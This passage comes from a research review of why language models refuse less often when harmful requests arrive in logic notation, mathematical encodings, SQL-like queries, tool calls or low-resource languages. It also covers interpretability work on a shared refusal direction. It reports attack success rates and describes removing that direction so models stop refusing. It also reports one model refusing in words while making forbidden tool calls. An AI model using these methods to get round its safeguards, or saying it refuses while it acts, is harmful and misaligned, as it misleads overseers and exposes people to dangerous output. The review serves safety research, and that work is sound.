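The logical versions came with extra text that set an academic context and asked for a concrete answer. To test whether this text explained the results, Peng and colleagues put the plain request in the same text. In the table, a request counts as answered if the Llama judge rated at least one of five attempts a success.

| Model | Logic, with the extra text | Plain request, with the extra text |
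|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 1% |

This is the best evidence so far that a notation can weaken refusal beyond the effect of the text around it. It also counts against the idea that alarming words are enough to trigger refusal, because a logical formula usually keeps such words as the names of properties. The control still leaves one difference, because an instruction to be concrete adds little to a plain request, but with a formula the model has the new task of interpreting the formula and then applying it.

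Peng and colleagues did not measure how well the models handled harmless requests in logic. They translated the formulas back into ordinary language and found them close in meaning to the originals, but this shows only that the formulas were accurate. Some models clearly had trouble interpreting them. When the formulas came from Chinese requests, Llama 3 8B gave no recognizable refusals on the first attempt, but the Llama judge classified only 42% of its answers as harmful. Peng and colleagues found that the smaller models often misinterpreted complex formulas in Chinese and Japanese and missed the point of the request.

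Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, tried to separate the effect of mathematical symbols from that of mathematical structure. They used a language model to rewrite 159 harmful requests as genuine problems in set theory, logic or quantum mechanics, and a simple program to add mathematical formatting to the same requests without changing their wording. Across the four models tested, attack success rates averaged 56% for the rewritten problems, 11% for the formatted text and 8% for the plain requests.

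Mathematical symbols therefore had little effect on their own. Ciphers weaken refusal by changing only the symbols, but unlike this formatting, they also hide the words. However, the rewritten problems differed from the formatted text in more than structure. Models had to solve the problems and give real-world examples, whereas they only had to recover the formatted message and respond to it. The rewriting may also have made the harmful purpose less obvious. Zhang and colleagues could have tested this by presenting the rewritten problems in ordinary sentences without mathematical symbols, but none of their six versions did so.

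The newest models in the study differed widely. GPT-5 complied with 27.7% of the set theory problems and 32.1% of the logic problems, compared with 2.5% of the plain requests. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 67.3%, 58.5% and 16.4%.

### Notations taught in the prompt

*Making Them a Malicious Database* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a prompt-defined notation. It rewrote harmful requests as short structured queries and explained the format with examples in the prompt. The queries imitated SQL and other existing languages, so the 13 models only had to learn a new use for familiar syntax. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, complied with 25 of the 50 requests it received in at least one query style.

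The models answered these queries in ordinary language, so the encoded openings that Wei and colleagues suspected of weakening refusal cannot explain these results. The models could evidently read the notation, because GPT-4-1106's rate fell from 92% to 28% when the model restated each query in ordinary language before answering. But Zou and colleagues did not test a plain request in the same prompt, so the prompt's framing may explain much of the compliance.

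Llama 3.1 70B refused more often when queries were written in the two styles closest to ordinary sentences, which supports the idea that distance from natural language affects refusal. GPT-4-1106, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a DeepSeek model showed little difference between styles.

The only notation in these studies that models had to learn entirely from examples comes from a security company. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 gave harmful answers in 24.0% of attempts with the notation and in none when asked directly. In the paper's survey of ten OpenAI models, six never complied, and the other four complied in roughly 2% to 15% of attempts.

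The harmful request stayed in plain English, so this tested framing rather than whether refusal carries over to a new notation. The prompt also contained examples of harmful answers. In a smaller test with five requests, GPT-5.4 complied in 58% of attempts when the prompt combined the notation with harmful examples. It never complied when the same examples appeared as ordinary questions and answers, or when the notation came without harmful examples. Neither was enough alone, so the result can't show what a notation taught only through harmless examples would do.

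### When the answer is a command

Many models can operate software by writing tool calls, short commands such as `set_timer(minutes=6)`. The developer lists the available commands and their fields in the prompt, so each set of tools is a small notation defined there, though models learn the general format in training. Tool calls can change the form of the answer while the request stays in English.

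Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matching versions of the same requests for ordinary chat and for a setting with tools. They then took the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe tool call:

D = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call) / (all requests refused in chat)

Across five open models, D ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. D shows more directly than the overall rate of unsafe calls whether refusal carries over, because it leaves out requests the model would have answered in chat anyway. A low D can still be misleading. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools for just 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B.

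Unlike the chat versions, the tool versions also named specific tools, so the form of the answer is not the only possible cause. Explicit safety reminders reduced D from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen, so Gemma at least could usually avoid unsafe calls when the prompt included a reminder.

A model can also refuse in words and act anyway. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that when prompts encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, 211 of its 266 written refusals came with a forbidden tool call. The model had evidently recognized a reason to refuse, so poor comprehension probably doesn't explain most of these calls. Some may have been exploratory steps that it took before deciding to refuse.

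### Separating the notation from the task

Studies of notations, like studies of ciphers, need to test the model on harmless tasks and on a plain request in the same setting. If the notation is invented, they also need to check that the model learned it from the prompt.

| Study | How models knew the notation | Harmless tasks tested | Plain request in the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Pretraining | No | Yes, readable inside the code |
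| Peng and colleagues | Pretraining | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | No | Partly, with a different task |
| Zou and colleagues | Pretraining and examples in the prompt | No | No |
| Polyakov and Kuznetsov | Examples in the prompt | No | The harmful request was always plain |
| Gupta and colleagues | Training and definitions in the prompt | Yes | Partly, with different wording |

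There appears to be no published study that meets all these conditions for a newly invented notation. A suitable experiment would vary the form of the request and the task independently. The recipe example gives four conditions:

| | Answer a question | Fill in a blank |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | A | B |
| Invented notation | C | D |

If A to D are the harmful-compliance rates for matching harmful requests, C − A is the effect of the notation and B − A is the effect of the task. When D is much higher than either effect alone would produce, the two changes reinforce each other, as the notation and the harmful examples did for GPT-5.4. The model should answer in ordinary sentences in all four conditions. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with answers in the notation to measure the effect of the answer's form.

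The definitions themselves might also trigger refusal before the model reads the request, because a prompt that defines a notation for a harmful subject has to describe that subject in words the model already knows. Researchers could check for this by placing the same definitions before a harmless request in the notation and seeing whether the model still refuses. They could also compare English labels with meaningless ones. A model might recognize harm from English labels alone, but it would have to apply the definitions it had just learned to recognize harm when the labels are meaningless.

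## One refusal direction across natural languages

Behavioral tests show that many models refuse less often in Yoruba than in English, but they don't show whether refusal works the same way inside the model in both languages. To find out, researchers identify a direction in a model's activations that controls refusal in English, then change the activations along it while the model handles requests in other languages. In several open models, the same direction controls refusal in many languages. Harmful requests in some languages seem to shift the activations only slightly along it, which could explain why those models still refuse less often in some languages than in others.

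### How to find a refusal direction

The activations for one token at one layer are a list of several thousand numbers. This list specifies a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, just as two numbers specify a point on a map. A direction is an arrow in that space.

The refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just after the end of each instruction, where the model is about to begin its answer. Then they averaged each set and subtracted:

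r = (mean activation for harmful instructions) − (mean activation for harmless instructions)

Individual instructions also differ in topic and wording, but averaging cancels much of that variation. Each layer and token position gives a different r, so Arditi and colleagues tested every candidate on another 32 instructions of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects.

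To measure how far an activation x lies along the direction, researchers scale r to a length of 1, written r̂, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results:

x · r̂ = x₁r̂₁ + x₂r̂₂ + … + xₙr̂ₙ

This sum is the projection of x onto the direction.

A difference between averages is only a correlation. If the harmful instructions happened to be longer, for example, r might reflect length, and refusal might not depend on it at all. To test for cause, Arditi and colleagues changed the activations while the model was running. They removed the direction with

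x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

which sets the projection to zero and leaves the rest of the activation as it was. In a separate test, they added it:

x′ = x + r

Adding the refusal direction moves the activations for a harmless instruction toward those for harmful ones. If the model then refuses the harmless instruction, the direction is enough to cause refusal. If a model stops refusing harmful requests when researchers remove the direction, its refusals depended on that direction.

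Both effects appeared across 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction did little other damage. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU before the removal and 79.8% after it. But scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently (from 61.8% to 59.5% for the same model), perhaps because some of its questions are close to topics that models refuse.

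Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and note that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. The yoga answer is consistent with this, since its stated reason was danger.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* describes removing the refusal direction before multilingual safety training, which makes the effect of the new training easier to see.

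### One direction or several

Later studies found that refusal has more internal structure than a single direction suggests. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimization instead of averaging. They found whole cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

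in which b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular directions and no λ is negative. All the models they tested had cones with up to five dimensions.

Perpendicular directions may still affect each other because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, a perpendicular one also weakened in later layers. They then searched for directions that barely affected each other and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these weakened refusal more than removing the original averaged direction did.

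Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but distinct. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The style of refusal differed between directions, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information. A single direction can therefore control refusal even if it describes only part of the mechanism.

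Repetitive training examples may explain why one direction has so much control. In Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, the argument runs as follows. Each training example pushes the model's activations toward producing the first token of a refusal. If nearly every refusal begins with "I'm sorry", these pushes all point in similar directions. Labunets measures their variety by a quantity called stable rank, which for the first tokens themselves is simply

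stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

The effective number of refusal openings equals 1 if all refusals begin alike and 4 if four openings are equally common. In OLMo 2 1B, more varied openings made it harder to disable refusal by removing one direction. The result comes from one small model, but it suggests that the single direction is partly a product of how developers write refusals.

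### The same direction in other languages

Wang and colleagues repeated the removal and addition tests in the languages from their behavioral study. Removing the English refusal direction raised the rate of harmful compliance in every language. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate in Yoruba rose from 57% to 87%.

When Wang and colleagues removed a refusal direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai instead of English, compliance rose to around 90% or more in nearly all the other languages. This held for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Adding the English direction lowered compliance. In Gemma, it fell to zero in most languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba.

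The directions from different languages were also nearly parallel, with high cosine similarity around the layers where Wang and colleagues extracted them. Their selection of requests may have contributed to this. Before computing a direction, they calculated a refusal score for each harmful request:

refusal score = log P − log(1 − P)

P is the probability that the answer begins with a typical refusal token, such as "I" in English or "Ich" in German. Wang and colleagues discarded harmful requests with negative scores, meaning those for which P was below one half.

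Each direction therefore came from requests that the model already tended to refuse. This selection is reasonable for testing whether refusals in different languages use the same mechanism, but it probably makes the directions look more alike than they would if all harmful requests had been used, especially in a language such as Yoruba, where the models rarely refuse. This is less of a concern for the removal and addition results, because the test requests included many that the models answered. Even with this selection, directions computed from Yoruba transferred poorly to most other languages.

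Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, looked for cones of refusal directions that work across 18 languages. In three open models, only the first direction in the cone clearly separated harmful from harmless requests outside English. The gap along this direction was 9.7 in English and 5.3 on average in other languages for Qwen2.5 7B, and 2.8 and 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B. The other directions did little outside English or made the separation worse. Their failure is more informative than the first direction's success, which is partly due to the search rewarding directions that worked across languages. English refusal may involve several directions, only one of which extends well to other languages.

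### How well harmful and harmless requests separate

If the direction is shared, something else must explain why models refuse less often in some languages. Wang and colleagues propose that harmful and harmless requests lie closer together outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each request, a is its average distance from requests of the same kind, and b is its average distance from requests of the other kind:

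s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average of s over all requests is close to 1 if harmful and harmless requests form tight groups that are far apart, and close to 0 if the groups overlap.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

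English has the highest score in every model, as Wang and colleagues expected. But Yoruba scores higher than German, Thai and Chinese in both Llama and Qwen. Llama refused 96.5% of harmful requests in German and rarely refused them in Yoruba, so a higher score doesn't guarantee more refusal.

Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's scores to compact groups that are still poorly separated. The scores may also reflect that the silhouette score measures distance in every direction, while refusal may depend mostly on distance along one direction. The harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets, so they differ in topic and style as well as harm. These differences could produce distinct groups in Yoruba even if the harmful requests hardly move along the refusal direction.

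Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence by comparing the activations of harmful requests that the models refused with those of harmful requests they answered. When they subtracted the average difference from the activations of the answered requests, compliance fell from 100% to 25% or less in all 18 combinations of three models and six languages. The shift thus made the models refuse most of the requests they had answered. However, some of the groups were very small, because Gemma answered only 1.4% of the harmful German requests. The six languages also did not include Yoruba.

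### An example with invented numbers

A model can have the same refusal direction in two languages and still refuse more often in one of them. Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the average harmless request lies at (0, 0) in both languages. The average harmful request lies at (3, 4) in language A and at (1.2, 1.6) in language B.

Subtracting the harmless average gives the directions (3, 4) and (1.2, 1.6). They point exactly the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1. Scaled to length 1, both become (0.6, 0.8). The projections of the average harmful requests are

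Language A: 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5

Language B: 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2

If the model refuses whenever the projection exceeds 3, it refuses the average harmful request in language A but answers it in language B. The next table shows how these projections change when researchers intervene.

| Change to the activations | Harmful, language A | Harmful, language B | Harmless, either language |
|---|---|---|---|
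| None | 5, refuses | 2, answers | 0, answers |
| Remove the direction | 0, answers | 0, answers | 0, answers |
| Add 2 along the direction | 7, refuses | 4, refuses | 2, answers |
| Add 4 along the direction | 9, refuses | 6, refuses | 4, refuses |

Adding a moderate amount of the refusal direction makes the model refuse harmful requests in language B without affecting harmless ones, but adding too much makes it refuse everything. Cosine similarity can't reveal the problem in language B because it depends only on the directions of two vectors, not their lengths.

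Ifebi and colleagues model refusal with a threshold of this kind and call the failure in language B "subthreshold activation". In languages with a moderate amount of data, such as Hindi and Turkish, a classifier could usually distinguish harmful from harmless requests by the models' activations, even where the models often complied with the harmful ones. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than chance in later layers, so the harm signal may be missing there. Ifebi and colleagues used a fixed threshold instead of measuring where each model begins to refuse, so the threshold is plausible but hasn't been established as the mechanism.

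Oppong and colleagues calculated how much of the English signal harmful requests retain in another language:

retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

If language A replaced English, language B would retain 40%. For literal translations, the retained share was below 10%, and sometimes negative, in 11 of 12 combinations of three models and four African languages. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Native speakers also judged Llama's Swahili refusals comparatively good. These measurements are correlational because Oppong and colleagues did not intervene on the activations. They also warn that splitting Amharic words into many tokens may have distorted the results.

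Unlike the directions in the example, most of theirs were far from parallel to the English one, with cosine similarities near zero. A weak signal could produce this result too. Suppose that harmful requests in a third language differ from harmless ones by only 0.5 along the shared direction, but by 2 along a perpendicular direction that reflects topic. The cosine similarity with language A is then

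0.5 / √(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 0.24

The model may still use the shared direction to refuse in this language, but a direction computed from requests in the language would mostly reflect their topic. Removing that computed direction would barely reduce refusal, while removing the one computed from language A would still reduce it.

### Directions from Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova tested whether directions transfer to and from languages with less data, using Qwen2.5 14B. The model already answered about nine in ten harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik before any intervention, so high compliance after removing a direction says little by itself. To correct for this ceiling, Ivanova calculated

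Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

This is the share of the remaining refusals that turned into compliance. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 97.7%, a gain of less than 10 points, but

Δ = (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) ≈ 0.81

so about 81% of the remaining refusals disappeared. The table gives the compliance rate after each removal, with Δ in parentheses.

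| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| From English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| From Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| From Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| From Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

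The English direction worked in all four languages, and the Belarusian one worked in all but Bashkir. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English. In Bashkir, removing it lowered compliance by nearly 16 points, although removing a refusal direction should raise compliance. This is roughly what we would expect if the refusal signal in Bashkir were weak, because the English direction can control refusal in Bashkir even though the Bashkir direction cannot.

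Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English (95% confidence interval about 30% to 37%) and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian, but had almost no effect in Bashkir or in Tajik itself. The Tajik direction therefore seems to contain part of the shared refusal signal. Ivanova concludes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably controls refusal in any of the languages, which is too strong for Tajik.

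The ceiling correction also makes some results less certain. Before removal, the model left only about 69 of the 572 test requests unanswered in Bashkir and 46 in Tajik, so a few answers can change Δ considerably. For the Belarusian direction in Bashkir, the confidence interval for compliance after removal corresponds to a Δ between about −0.08 and 0.35. Δ can't exceed 1, but it can fall far below zero when compliance starts near 100%, so the value of −1.30 exaggerates a moderate drop in compliance.

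Adding the English direction reduced harmful compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Compliance fell by about half in Bashkir and Tajik, as it did for Yoruba in Gemma. If harmful requests in these languages start further below the refusal threshold, adding the same direction would move fewer of them above it.

However, neither Ivanova nor Wang and colleagues report how adding the direction affected harmless requests in these languages. Adding it can make a model refuse harmless requests, such as one to discuss yoga, so some of the restored refusals in Bashkir and Tajik may not depend on whether the request is harmful.

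Silhouette scores follow refusal more closely in Ivanova's study than in Wang and colleagues' study. Ivanova's scores were 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir, which is almost the same order as the model's refusal rates. But Yoruba had scored 0.29 in Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model of the same family, so the link between separation and refusal may not hold across models.

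The extraction method may also have missed a usable direction in Bashkir or Tajik. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. The two were more similar five to ten layers after that layer, and the Tajik and English directions were most similar five to ten layers before it. Ivanova did not test interventions at those layers. If she also discarded requests that the model didn't tend to refuse, as Wang and colleagues did, she would have had few left in languages where the model answered about nine out of ten requests. Translation errors, particularly in Bashkir, are another possible cause.

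The positive results for languages with more data come from several model families, while the failures in Bashkir and Tajik come from one model. It is therefore fairly well established that a small open model can use the same refusal direction across languages, but less clear how often a direction from a low-resource language fails.

### What a shared direction implies for new encodings

None of these studies tested the refusal direction on an encoding that a model learned from its prompt. If one direction controls refusal in English, Chinese and Thai, a model does not need a separate refusal mechanism for each script. The same direction could then plausibly produce refusals in a new cipher, even without safety training in that cipher. A shared direction also counts against a strict form-bound account, in which each language has its own link between wording and refusal.

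A shared direction does not guarantee that a harmful request in a cipher will activate it strongly enough to cause a refusal. Unlike the natural languages in these studies, a new cipher is absent from pretraining, so the model might represent the harm only weakly, or only after it has started to answer. Researchers usually compute the direction from activations earlier than that, just before the answer begins.

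An encoding might also trigger refusal regardless of harm. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests in plain text. When they replaced letters with similar-looking characters and announced the encoding in the prompt, it refused 99% of both. Qwen2.5 7B still distinguished between them, refusing 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. Llama may behave this way because the unusual format moves every request past its refusal threshold. The study can't confirm this, because the researchers withdrew their attempt to explain the effect from the model's activations.

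To test the direction in a new cipher, researchers could compute it from plain English in an open model, then measure the projections of matching harmful and harmless requests in English and in the cipher. If refusals of encoded requests depend on the shared direction, removing it should eliminate them. If the cipher only weakens the projections of harmful requests, adding a small amount of the direction should restore refusal without affecting the harmless requests. If harmful and harmless requests have the same projection in the cipher, adding the direction could not make the model refuse only the harmful ones, regardless of the amount. Adding a random direction of the same size would show whether any change that large has a similar effect.

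## How harm is recognized in a newly learned encoding

To refuse an encoded request because it is harmful, a model has to work out what the request means, recognize the harm and connect it to refusal. In a small open model that had learned a letter cipher, researchers found a harm signal in encoded requests, but it was less distinct than in plain text and absent from the early layers. Copying activations from the plain-text request into the encoded one prevented nearly all harmful answers. These results fit the weak-signal account, although the copying may have worked only because it supplied the model with the plain-text request.

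### Where decoding happens

Llama 3 8B, the model in these experiments, has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each layer computes new activations for every token. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP processes each token separately.

With the one-letter shift, the harmless question "How do I bake bread?" becomes "Ipx ep J cblf csfbe?" The model has to decode "csfbe" before it can use what it knows about bread, which leaves fewer layers for any step that depends on knowing the topic. The model also runs through all its layers again for each token it writes, so it might recognize what a request means only after it has started to answer.

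Li and colleagues tested which layers their fine-tuned model needed for decoding. They had trained it with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds small trainable components to the layers. By switching off these components in some layers, they could remove part of what the model had learned about the cipher. The table gives the model's accuracy on 300 benchmark questions and how often it recovered the plain text.

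| LoRA additions | Accuracy, plain text | Accuracy, encoded | Decoding success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on | 52.3% | 57.0% | 85.3% |
| Layers 0–7 off | 54.7% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Layers 8–15 off | 53.7% | 11.3% | 67.7% |
| Layers 16–23 off | 55.3% | 24.3% | 70.0% |
| Layers 24–31 off | 53.0% | 36.0% | 74.3% |
| Only layers 0–7 on | 65.7% | 17.3% | 48.7% |

The model needed the additions in layers 0 to 7 to decode. Without them it could decode almost nothing, though its plain-text accuracy did not fall. These additions were not sufficient for answering, since with only them on, the model decoded nearly half the questions but answered just 17.3% correctly.

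This does not mean that decoding is complete by layer 7, because training had fitted the later additions to the output of the earlier ones, and removing the early ones would also disrupt the later ones. Fine-tuning had also taught this model to write out the plain text, and a model that learns a cipher from a prompt may decode it in other layers. Li and colleagues do not claim that fine-tuning and learning from a prompt share a mechanism.

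### How to read a probe's score

A probe looks for information in a model's activations without changing them. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations, and researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that harmful requests in a training set score higher than harmless ones. They then test the probe on other requests.

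A common measure of success is AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 100%, and guessing gives about 50%.

Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 89%.

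If every score were ten times smaller, the AUC would still be 89%, because the order would be the same. But a model that refused whenever the score exceeded 0.55 would go from refusing two of the three harmful requests to refusing none. AUC therefore measures how well a probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones, not whether the signal is strong enough to cause a refusal.

### The harm signal in encoded requests

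Li and colleagues paired each harmful test request with a matching harmless one and wrote both in plain text and in the cipher. They trained probes on separate plain-text pairs, then applied them to the encoded pairs without retraining.

| Form of the test requests | Layers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 16–20 | About 99% |
| Encoded | 0–7 | About 50% |
| Encoded | 16–20 | About 80% |

The harmful and harmless requests in each encoded pair are both in the cipher and share a subject, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the cipher or the topic. An AUC of 80% means the model represented harm in the cipher at least partly as it does in plain text. This is hard to reconcile with the strictest form-bound view, in which nothing about harm carries over, but it does not show that the signal was connected to refusal.

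The chance-level result in layers 0 to 7 makes sense if the model was still decoding there. Li and colleagues conclude that the harm signal emerges later than in plain text, but they give no plain-text AUC for those layers, so the size of the delay is unclear.

The 80% could also describe quite different situations. The signal might be somewhat weak in every request, or it might be clear in some and absent in others. If the model recognized harm perfectly in 60% of the harmful requests and not at all in the rest, the AUC would be

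0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

The second situation would fit the meaning-bound account if the model had misunderstood the requests that showed no signal. But decoding failures alone probably can't explain the result. The model recovered the plain text of 85.3% of the benchmark questions, and if it recognized harm in the same share of harmful requests, the AUC would be about 93%. Comparing the probe's scores on encoded requests the model refused with its scores on those it answered would help distinguish the two situations.

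The probe may also have missed some of the harm signal, because it was trained on plain text and the model might represent harm in the cipher along a different direction. A probe trained on encoded requests could find such a direction, but Li and colleagues report no such test.

### Probes tested on unseen ciphers

Youstra and colleagues (2025) included ciphers in a probe's training in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, and their results look much better. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B on different ciphers and on harmless tasks, then trained a single probe on activations from several copies. The probe correctly classified 96.8% of harmful requests in a letter substitution it had not seen, 99.3% in a cipher that hides words in lines of verse, and 99.5% in one based on a grid of letters.

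The probe did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers when it was trained only on plain text, but much better when one family of ciphers was added to its training. Youstra and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent harm independently of the encoding.

But all the encoded requests in their tests were harmful, and all the harmless ones were in plain text and went to different copies of the model. The probe could therefore have scored 99% by detecting encoded text or traces of the harmful fine-tuning. The large improvement after adding one family of ciphers would also be expected if the probe had learned to treat encoded text as harmful.

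Youstra and colleagues also found at least 100 perpendicular directions that each separated the two groups almost perfectly, and they interpret this as evidence that the model represents harm in many dimensions. This finding has the same problem, because encoded and plain text differ in so many ways that many directions could separate them without representing harm. To test whether the directions affect the model's behavior, the researchers pushed activations along some of them. In their printed examples, a strong push either way along the main direction weakened refusal, so the disturbance itself may have been responsible.

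The 80% from Li and colleagues is therefore better evidence about harm than the 99%. A provider might still find the more accurate probe useful as a filter if blocking harmless encoded text is acceptable.

### Copying activations from the plain request

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether activations affect behavior, researchers can run the model on two inputs, copy selected activations from one run into the other, and observe how the output changes. This is called activation patching. If a model gives a confused answer to the encoded question about bread, but a good one after activations are copied in from the run on the plain question, those activations contained something that the encoded run lacked.

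Li and colleagues copied activations from the model's run on each harmful plain-text request into its run on the encoded version. They replaced the MLP outputs in some early layers and the attention outputs in some middle layers. The last column gives the models' plain-text rates from the main experiments.

| Examples in fine-tuning | Harmful compliance, encoded | Encoded, with patching | Plain text |
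|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 52% | 2% | 1.7% |
| One-tenth harmful | 68% | 8% | 3.7% |

Patching reduced harmful compliance nearly to the plain-text rate. The 52% is higher than the 40.3% average for the same kind of model in the main experiments, but the gap is small compared with the effect of patching. Li and colleagues conclude that encoded requests only weakly engage the model's usual safety processing, and that this contributes directly to its failure to refuse them.

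The experiment's large effect is less specific evidence for this than it seems. Activations from the plain request carry any harm signal, but they also carry the request's topic, wording and grammar, and the fact that it is in ordinary English. Copying them may therefore have much the same effect as replacing the encoded request with the plain one, and the form-bound account also predicts that refusal would return in that case.

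Li and colleagues also report only how often the model complied with harmful requests after patching. Some of the drop in compliance might come from confused answers, since patching mixes activations from two different texts. They could address this by counting refusals separately or by patching harmless requests to see whether the model can still answer them.

More selective patches could show what the encoded run lacked. Each row of the table describes a different patch into an encoded harmful request.

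| Activations copied | Informative result |
|---|---|
| From a different harmful request in plain text | If the model refuses the encoded request, it may need only a general harm signal |
| From the matching harmless request in plain text | If the model answers the harmless request instead, patching replaces the whole request |
| Only the part along the plain-text harm direction | If the model refuses, the harm signal itself was probably too weak |

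Copying only the part along the harm direction would be the most direct test of the weak-signal account, because it would leave the rest of the encoded request unchanged.

Apparently no one has published measurements of this kind for a cipher that a model learned entirely from its prompt. The measurements require access to a model's activations, and the models that learned ciphers most convincingly from prompts, such as Gemini 3 Flash, are closed. The closest evidence comes from open models that learned new meanings for familiar words.

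### New meanings from the prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) studied how a prompt changes a model's representations of words. In one experiment, they placed 16 unrelated everyday words at random on a four-by-four grid, so the words' ordinary meanings gave no clue to which were neighbors. They made a sequence by repeatedly moving from one word to a neighboring one and writing it down. Llama 3.1 8B was given only this sequence and had to continue it with a grid neighbor of the last word.

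As the sequence grew longer, the average activations for the words took on the layout of the grid. Park and colleagues measured this with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ equals 1 if words i and j are neighbors and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighboring words have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly, which suggests that the model learned the structure before it could use it well. Simply remembering which words had followed each other could not explain the improvement.

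The new structure appeared mainly in later layers. When the words formed a ring with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides, the two words still had similar activations in layer 6, as one would expect of two fruits. By about layer 26 their activations were far apart, like their positions on the ring.

Stronger associations were harder to override. Park and colleagues also put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The usual order still accounted for the largest differences between the model's activations, while the scrambled order appeared in smaller ones. Yet with enough context, the model followed the scrambled order accurately.

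A model can act on a meaning from its prompt while an older meaning remains more prominent in its activations. If refusal depended mainly on the more prominent meaning, a model could understand a harmful redefined request well enough to answer it and still fail to refuse. This would matter most for invented notations that reuse ordinary words, because a cipher string such as "csfbe" has little earlier meaning to compete with the new one.

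### A check too early or a signal too weak

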